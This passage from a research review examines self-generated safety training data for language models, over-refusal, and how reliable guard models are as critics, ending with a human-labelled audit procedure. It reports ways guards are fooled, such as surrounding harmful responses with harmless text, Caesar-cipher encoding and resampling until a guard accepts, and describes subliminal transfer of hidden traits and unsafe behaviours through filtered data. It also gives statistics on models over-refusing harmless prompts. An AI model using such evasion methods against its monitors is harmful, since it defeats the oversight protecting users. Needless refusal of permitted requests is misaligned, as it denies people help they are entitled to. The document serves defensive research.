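On Llama 3, dropping the failures lowered harm by one point, not much more than the variation between repeated runs, while rewriting them lowered it by more than five points. OLMo 2 was already so safe that the choice made little difference. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to the hard prompts, since a model has little to learn from prompts it already answers safely. This is the best evidence that discarding a self-generated failure can waste a useful prompt.

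This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new responses alone. Unsafe answers usually made up less than a tenth of the generated data, but step 5 can raise the rewritten cases to half of the safety examples. The version that dropped failures had no rewritten cases whose share could be raised.

Their results also leave out over-refusal. In one of the paper's "unsafe" answers, Llama 3 agrees to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, which many people would consider a legitimate request. The method turns this answer into a refusal. Llama 3's accuracy on the five training tasks barely changed, but those are mathematics and multiple-choice tasks, so they would not detect refusals of requests like this one. WildGuard also selected the answers to rewrite and scored the final models, the same weakness as in ThinkSafe.

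Adding more safety data sometimes made results worse. When the share of safety examples rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's harmful responses to jailbreaks increased from 0.86% to 8.07% after mathematics training. Fang and colleagues suspect that the extra data adds noise. Another possibility is that the supply of hard cases, the prompts the model had failed on, ran out. These were meant to make up half of the safety data, or about 360 examples at a 10% share and 1,075 at 30%. If the model had produced fewer than 1,075 failures, easy prompts would have made up the rest at the 30% share.

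Safety data from other sources was less dependable. Adding only the responses labelled safe from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, to Llama 3's training raised its rate of harmful responses from 6.28% to 31.60%. OLMo 2 was the only one of the four models with public safety training data, and the self-generated data worked about as well on it as the original data, with harmful response rates of 0.50% and 0.60% respectively.

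### A strict filter with plenty of candidates

Strict filtering looks much better in *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), where a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the responses. The researchers collected 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each prompt along with a written safety policy. GPT-4o then scored every answer from 1 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant policy, and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 answers, or 5.8%, got full marks on all three. The researchers removed examples from the most common sources and types of harm until 1,000 remained.

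They compared these with 1,000 lower-scoring examples from the same pool and with small and large samples of SafeChain. The table gives the average share of safe responses on four benchmarks.

| Training data | R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 lower-scoring examples | 76.0% | 83.9% |
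| STAR-1, 1,000 top-scoring examples | 90.3% | 93.3% |

The last two rows are the cleanest test we know of for strictness in safety data. The teacher and the number of examples are the same in both, and Llama Guard rather than GPT-4o judged the results. Higher-scoring data added 14.3 points in one model and 9.4 in the other, while forty times as much SafeChain data added only 5.2 and 3.5.

Wang and colleagues attribute STAR-1's lead over SafeChain to its reasoning about policies, but the mix of prompts may also contribute. All of STAR-1's prompts are harmful, while 55% of SafeChain's are harmless, so a thousand random SafeChain examples contain only about 450 harmful prompts.

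STAR-1's strict filtering also didn't reduce the amount of training data in this comparison, because the researchers had about 41 candidates for every example they kept. A translation developer can similarly generate more text to replace what the filter rejects. A small model writing its own responses may produce far fewer that deserve full marks. We know of no experiment that varies the threshold on self-generated safety data while keeping the number of examples fixed.

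The pool contained no harmless requests, so GPT-4o's three scores could not show whether a response wrongly refused one. Two models trained on STAR-1 answered only 68.9% of the safe XSTest prompts. To fix this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones, and added 915 of them with helpful answers. The models then answered 78.1%, but their average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

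In Lee and colleagues' main comparison, ThinkSafe had a better safety average than STAR-1 on six of the seven models. The exception was R1-Distill-8B, where STAR-1 averaged 13.6% and ThinkSafe 19.1% (lower is safer), though the model trained with STAR-1 reasoned less well. ThinkSafe used up to 40 times as many training examples, including harmless ones, so its lead doesn't show that self-generated responses are better per example.

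### How many examples are enough?

A thousand examples can make a model refuse most harmful requests. STAR-1 used 1,000, and Fang and colleagues mixed in about 700 to 1,000 per run. Avoiding over-refusal seems to depend more on which examples the developer includes.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, resisted over 90% of attacks after training on refusals, but also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. In the early and middle phases of training, the probability of refusing completely normal prompts reached about 10%, so stopping sooner would not necessarily prevent excessive refusals.

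Adding safety data can increase or decrease over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, training a Llama model on more bare refusals made it less willing to answer safe prompts. The paper also compared training on refusal statements, reasons for refusing, or both, with 256 to 2,048 safety examples. At every size, the models trained only on reasons wrongly refused the fewest prompts.

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* reports that over-refusal fell steadily as the training set grew from 500 to 3,000 examples, until it was almost negligible. The data teaches the model to assess whether a request is harmful before answering. The paper hypothesizes that a small set teaches this routine but shows too few kinds of harmful and harmless prompts for the model to judge them well. This fits the other results. More examples of the same refusal make the model more likely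 to refuse any prompt, while a wider range of harmful and harmless prompts can teach it which ones to refuse.

More data can also reduce harm when each example teaches very little. SafePath trains a model only to begin its reasoning with "Let's think about safety first", not on the rest of the response. With SafePath's usual 400 examples, Qwen3-8B's safety average was 20.7% (lower is better), no better than before training. When Lee and colleagues applied SafePath to ThinkSafe's much larger set of prompts, the average improved to 11.5%, and over-refusal rose only from 1.2% to 2.0%. ThinkSafe, which trains on complete responses, reached 4.5% with the same prompts.

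## How reliable are safety critics, and how can their errors be measured?

In most of the safety experiments so far, a guard model filtered the training data, scored the trained model, or did both. Guards' error rates vary widely between tests. Llama Guard 3 accepted 4% of the harmful responses in one test and more than a third in another. Developers therefore can't rely on a published figure and have to measure the errors on the data they are filtering.

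### Error rates on ordinary and altered responses

A safety critic has two error rates: $\psi$, the share of harmful responses it accepts, and $1-\phi$, the share of good responses it rejects. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured both for four critics on 100 responses, half of them labelled harmful by people. They then had a language model retell the responses as stories. In a separate test, they added harmless text before and after each original response.

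| Harmful accepted / good rejected | Original responses | Retold as stories | Surrounded by harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% / 12% | 12% / 6% | 100% / 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% / 12% | 2% / 18% | 28% / 4% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% / 22% | 36% / 14% | 12% / 16% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% / 10% | 70% / 4% | 90% / 2% |

A human annotator gave every story the same label as its original, so the correct labels stayed the same even when the critics' answers changed. WildGuard was the best critic on the original responses and the worst when text was added around them. The added text was a deliberate attack, but chatbots often put polite remarks and warnings around their answers without any attack. The test included only 50 harmful responses, so WildGuard's 2% error rate is a single mistake, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 10.6%.

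*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 5,000 English and Chinese examples, each with a prompt, reasoning and a final response. The most balanced guard on final responses, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, accepted 10.6% of the harmful ones and rejected 14.8% of the safe ones. On reasoning, the rates were 13.7% and 15.8%. Most of the other guards also did worst on reasoning, and that matters because reasoning models usually train on their reasoning as well as their answers. The reasoning can be harmful even when the answer is safe, as when one model in the study worked out how to hide mace from airport security and then refused to explain it.

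Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, the two guards used for most of the self-generated safety data, had F1 scores of only 66.0 and 69.9 on final responses. Both missed harmful content more often than they raised false alarms. We calculate from these results that Llama Guard 3 accepted 34% to 51% of the harmful responses, and WildGuard 30% to 46%.

When the prompts were encoded, for example with a Caesar cipher, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 on final responses fell from 86.1 to 35.2. Language mattered less in this test. Seventeen of the 18 guards scored higher on Chinese responses than on English ones, though the two sets may differ in difficulty. *Exstill* (2026) reports a larger language effect for Llama Guard 4, which trailed a leading guard by 13 to 15 F1 points in English and by more in five other languages.

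*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. The researchers attacked four models with five methods, kept the outputs that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, people found only 1,437 of these harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages attached to its counts.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance. Keeping only flagged outputs made the test unusually hard, because it excluded the plain refusals that any judge would recognise.

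One attack in that study sampled up to 10,000 outputs per request and picked the one a judge rated most harmful. It seemed to be the most successful attack on one of the models, but it was the least successful after correction for the judge's false alarms. A developer who resamples until a guard accepts a response similarly risks selecting a harmful response that the guard failed to detect.

### Why harm is harder to label than mistranslation

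Whether a response is harmful depends on the policy applied, whereas any bilingual reader can see that *vier Karten* does not mean "eight maps". *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores for Llama Guard 3 that range from 44.9 to 90.4 on five sets of labelled responses. Because policies differ, Qwen3Guard has a strict mode and a loose mode. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the strict mode did better on one set (70.9 against 63.4) and the loose mode did better on another (93.7 against 92.1). The model was the same, so the two sets must use different thresholds for harm.

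Some of the "errors" in Wu and colleagues' study are disputes of this kind. An OpenAI guard flagged a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice, but the benchmark labelled it safe. The same guard passed a crude sexual comedy that the benchmark labelled unsafe. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled a response harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. Many of those responses would be labelled harmless under a policy that counted a response as harmful only if it would help a criminal.

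Annotators also disagree even when they follow the same policy. Datasets often publish only the majority label, which makes a two-to-one split look the same as a unanimous vote. Eiras and colleagues used the majority vote of three people, and Wu and colleagues used that of three language models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked 90 batches of work by hired labellers and agreed with 95% of the labels. Even this good level of agreement limits how accurately a critic's errors can be measured. If 5% of the responses labelled harmful are really safe, a perfect critic will accept them and appear to have a $\psi$ of 5%.

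There is also no reference answer to check a response against, since many different refusals of the same request are acceptable.

### Critics that share errors

A critic is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Lee and colleagues trained R1-Distill-8B, among other models, on data filtered by Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 and R1-Distill-8B were both built on Llama 3.1, so they could plausibly misjudge the same requests.

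We can look for such an effect in Wu and colleagues' results, because half of their generators were Qwen3 models and half were Gemma models. Qwen3Guard-8B, built on Qwen3, had an F1 score of 83.7 on final responses by Qwen3 models and 83.6 on those by Gemma models. ShieldGemma-9B, built on an earlier Gemma, did much worse on the Gemma responses (51.2 against 62.0), but so did Llama Guard 2 (58.1 against 66.6), which is not built on Gemma. These figures give no clear sign that guards are worse at judging models from their own family. They are weak evidence, though, because F1 combines missed harmful responses and false alarms into one score, and one of the three models that supplied the correct labels was also a Qwen model. Direct measurements of whether safety critics favour their own family's style are scarce.

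Safety critics can share errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on outputs that the other three judges had all misjudged. Some of those cases may be mistakes in the human labels, which would make every judge look wrong. But for several types of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently disagreed with people, so a majority vote would not have helped.

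Developers usually address this by using critics with different base models and training data. As with repeated votes from one critic, this helps only as much as the critics' mistakes differ. A developer can measure the overlap by running two critics on the same set of human-labelled responses and counting the harmful ones that both accept.

### Critics that reward caution

A guard can also cause over-refusal by rejecting good answers on sensitive subjects. *Poly-Guard* (2025) includes a test based on the rules of FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States. On this test, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 40% of the safe items, with rates from 22% to 75% across twelve risk categories. WildGuard wrongly flagged 0.1%, but that may only mean it flags almost nothing in this field. *Exstill* shows a similar trade-off. Of the guards it compares, Llama Guard 4 had the lowest false-alarm rate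 (6.8%, against up to 29.2%) but also a much lower F1.

Such errors can raise the share of refusals in the training data. Suppose a model responds to a harmless financial question 100 times, with 90 answers and 10 refusals. The guard wrongly rejects 40% of the answers and accepts every refusal. This leaves 54 answers and 10 refusals, so the share of refusals rises from 10% to 16%. If each new model reproduces the data it trained on, the share reaches 24% after the second round and 34% after the third. A test that counts only accepted harmful responses would miss this problem, because the guard never accepts one in this example.

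Language-model judges may add to the problem because they respond to tone. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested how five superficial features affect judges' safety ratings and found that apologetic wording misled most of the judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a finding that an apologetic opening alone can shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. Refusals usually open with an apology, so a judge with this bias would favour them even when a helpful answer was just as safe.

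Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, describe another way in which training against a guard can go wrong. If a model learns only to avoid being flagged, it can stop as soon as its responses are just inside the guard's threshold, where the guard is least reliable in both directions. They instead reward distance from the threshold. If $t$ is the guard's estimate of the probability that a response is unsafe and $u$ is a score for helpfulness, the reward is

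$$R = u + |t - 0.5|$$

Each model was tested together with the guard that would filter its output. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average harm score fell from 0.19 to 0.04 with no loss of helpfulness. However, the trained models were compared with untrained ones, not with models trained simply to avoid the guard, so the experiment doesn't show that avoiding the threshold caused the improvement. The reward also treats a clearly harmful response as no worse than a clearly safe one, because the guard will block the harmful one. That makes sense only if the guard stays in place when people use the model.

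A simpler safeguard is to reject refusals of harmless prompts. WildGuard and PolyGuard already label whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful, so a developer could use their labels to find these refusals. But the prompt labels can also be wrong. PolyGuard-8B flagged 9.1% of the safe prompts in Wu and colleagues' test as harmful, and a developer using it would keep refusals of those prompts.

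### Faults that no single example shows

All these methods assume that a careful reader could find the bad examples. Research on subliminal learning suggests that this isn't always possible. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025:

1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
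2. Have it continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Discard any output that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. Train a copy of the original model, the student, on what remains, without the instruction about the animal.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one of Nief and colleagues' runs, training on numbers raised the share of a Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. No reader or guard model could have found any mention of wolves in those numbers.

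*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports the same effect with ordinary prose. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences, and a strict filter kept only paraphrases with the same meaning. The student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences were about something else, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference. A round trip that checks for preserved meaning would have accepted these paraphrases too.

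Unsafe habits can spread in this way too, not only preferences for certain animals. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a filter removed between 39% and 84% of a biased teacher's outputs, but at most three in 400 from unbiased teachers. The researchers suggest that the selection of prompts that survive the filter might carry the bias, so the set as a whole could be biased even if every example passed inspection. The evidence for this is weak, because larger models passed on the bias even when the filter kept most of their data.

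Researchers disagree about how much developers should worry. Nief and colleagues call the effect an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and never occurred in Llama 3.1. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 19.9% of the time when its system prompt named ChatGPT instead of Qwen. But Cloud and colleagues found strong and consistent effects in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method isn't public. Many developers also use LoRA, so the effect could matter to them even if it is limited to that method.

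According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), researchers have not observed traits passing from teacher to student when the two come from different base models. With self-generated data, the teacher and student are the same model, but an instruction can give the teacher traits that the student lacks. Lee and colleagues remove their refusal instruction before training, much as Cloud and colleagues removed the instruction about animals. The model is supposed to learn the refusals, but it might also learn other effects of the instruction, such as more suspicion of users in general. Nobody seems to have tested this.

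Checking a dataset as a whole may reveal problems that are missed when examples are checked one at a time. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, convert a dataset's responses into numerical representations of their meaning, subtract those of clean responses, and see which topic best matches the difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the agreement between their guesses and the true topics was 0.83 when they knew which model had been the teacher and 0.46 when they didn't. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that compares how different datasets change a student's weights and looks for a component the changes share, which doesn't require knowing the trait in advance.

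### Harmless data that weakens safety

Ordinary instruction data can make a model less safe without any hidden trait. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this with Dolly and Alpaca, two public sets of harmless instructions and answers. They used Llama Guard 3 to rank the examples in each set by how likely they were to be unsafe, then trained Llama 3 on 1,000 examples from either end of the ranking. The table shows the share of harmful answers the trained models gave on a benchmark of direct harmful requests.

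| Training examples | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.75% | 12.75% |
| 1,000 at random | 37.00% | 36.75% |
| 1,000 that Llama Guard 3 ranked safest | 66.75% | 18.75% |
| 1,000 that Llama Guard 3 ranked least safe | 82.50% | 43.75% |
| 1,000 that the DataShield method ranked safest | 2.00% | 1.50% |

Llama Guard 3's ranking was useful on Alpaca, but on Dolly the examples it ranked safest did far more damage than random ones. Llama Guard 3 also scored the trained models, but this can't explain the Dolly result, because its own scores showed that the examples it ranked safest had led to harmful answers. A guard estimates whether an example is harmful to read, not what a model will learn from it.

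Zhang and colleagues found that the trained model could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones but had become more inclined to comply with both. Their method measures how far each example pushes the model in that direction. They take the average internal activity of the model on compliant answers to harmful prompts, subtract the average on refusals, and call the result the compliance direction $v$. The score of an example is

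$$\big(h(y') - h(y)\big)\cdot v$$

where $h(y')$ is the model's internal activity on the answer in the dataset and $h(y)$ its activity on the answer it would have written itself. If the model wrote the dataset's answer under the same conditions, the two terms should be close and the score near zero. By this measure, self-generated answers to harmless prompts ought to be fairly safe training data.

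After training on 10,000 Dolly examples, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 79% of the requests. Dropping the riskiest fifth of the examples reduced this only to 60%, so whatever made the model comply was evidently spread through much of the data.

A separate method with the same name, *DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), did better on a different model. It averages the risk scores from three models so that a developer can reuse the filtered data for other models. After training on Alpaca, Phi-3 gave harmful answers to 62.0% of the requests in one benchmark. Filtering the data reduced this to 17.2%, while removing examples at random reduced it only to 59.1%.

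### Judging a critic's advice by its effect

Another approach is to check whether the critic's feedback improves the result. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model comment on a stronger model's answers, which the stronger model then revised. They kept a comment only if it was relevant and useful and the revised answer was correct. They trained the stronger model to give the answers it would have given with comments, without seeing any.

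On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as length limits, the strong model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On difficult science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Comments could also make answers worse. In an earlier test without training, the strong model had 16 attempts at each science question. It got at least one attempt right on 83.8% of questions without comments, 90.4% with the weak model's comments, and 83.3% with comments chosen because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

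The filter works because a science question has a known answer and a program can check a length limit. Safety data has no equivalent check. If the strong model revises a response to a harmful request, checking whether the revision is safe requires another safety critic, which makes errors too. A developer could instead train a model on a batch of data and have people label its answers to a fixed set of prompts. This is much slower and evaluates whole batches rather than single examples, but it would catch the kind of damage that Dolly caused.

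### An audit procedure

None of the critics is reliable enough to use without checking, and the checks need human labels. A developer could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what counts as harmful and what counts as an unnecessary refusal. Sort the prompts into categories by their source or by hand. (The best guard in Wu and colleagues' test scored only 62 on naming the category of a harmful prompt.)
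2. In each category, draw random samples of accepted and rejected responses. Have two people label each response without seeing the critic's verdict, and record where they disagree.
3. Estimate $\phi$, $\psi$ and the error rate among the kept responses, with a confidence interval for each.
4. Draw new samples after every round of training, because the critic's error rates change with the generator.
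5. Evaluate the final model with a different critic, and have people label a sample of its answers too.

The rejected sample is necessary because the accepted one shows only how many bad responses got through, not how many the critic caught or how many good ones it threw away. Let $a$ be the acceptance rate, $e_A$ the share of bad responses in the accepted sample, and $e_R$ the share in the rejected sample. Then

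$$\psi = \frac{a\,e_A}{a\,e_A + (1-a)\,e_R} \qquad\qquad \phi = \frac{a\,(1-e_A)}{a\,(1-e_A) + (1-a)(1-e_R)}$$

Suppose a critic accepts 8,200 of 10,000 responses. People label 400 of the accepted responses and find 29 bad ones, then label 200 of the rejected responses and find 156 bad ones. An estimated 7.25% of the accepted responses are bad, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 10%. The formulas give a $\psi$ of 0.30 and a $\phi$ of 0.95. Both of these estimates depend on both samples, so the simplest way to get their confidence intervals is to resample each set of labels with replacement many times and see how much the estimates vary.

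### How many labels does a 2% error rate need?

A critic with a $\psi$ of 2% accepts one harmful response in 50 on average. If a developer tests it on 50 harmful responses, the chance of seeing no mistake at all is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the number of harmful responses $n$ must satisfy

$$0.98^{n} \le 0.05$$

which gives $n = 149$. If the critic rejects all 149, the developer can be 95% confident that $\psi$ is below 2%. If it accepts one, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 3.7%. Measuring a 2% rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 harmful responses. These numbers apply to each category separately, so ten categories would need 1,490 harmful responses just for the basic test.

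The developer also has to find the harmful responses. If a fifth of the generator's output is harmful, finding 149 harmful responses means labelling about 745 randomly chosen ones. The search takes longer if the generator produces harmful responses less often. In Lee and colleagues' data for Qwen3-8B, Llama Guard 3 rejected only about 30 of nearly 18,000 responses to harmful prompts. Suppose those 30 were harmful and the guard missed another 30, so that $\psi$ was 50%. About one accepted response in 600 would then be harmful, and a random sample of 1,000 accepted responses would have nearly a one-in-five chance of containing no harmful ones. Such a rare error may do little damage in that dataset, but the developer would learn almost nothing about the guard from the sample.

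An easier way to measure a guard's errors is to give it responses already known to be harmful, much as Oksanen planted errors in translations. Rajput and colleagues found that a critic can catch one generator's errors and miss another's, so these responses should resemble the generator's own mistakes. One way to get realistic examples is to run the generator without the instruction to refuse and have people pick out the harmful answers.

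Critic errors also distort the final evaluation. If $q$ is the share of a model's answers that the evaluating critic flags, the true harmful share is

$$\frac{q - (1-\phi)}{\phi - \psi}$$

If a critic passes 95% of safe answers ($\phi = 0.95$) and misses 10% of unsafe ones ($\psi = 0.10$), a model with 9% of its answers flagged has a true unsafe rate of about 4.7%, and a perfectly safe model would have 5% flagged. Differences of a few points between safety methods can therefore come entirely from the critic's errors. The correction is accurate only if the two rates are, so the developer should estimate them from the final model's answers rather than reuse the rates measured on the training data.
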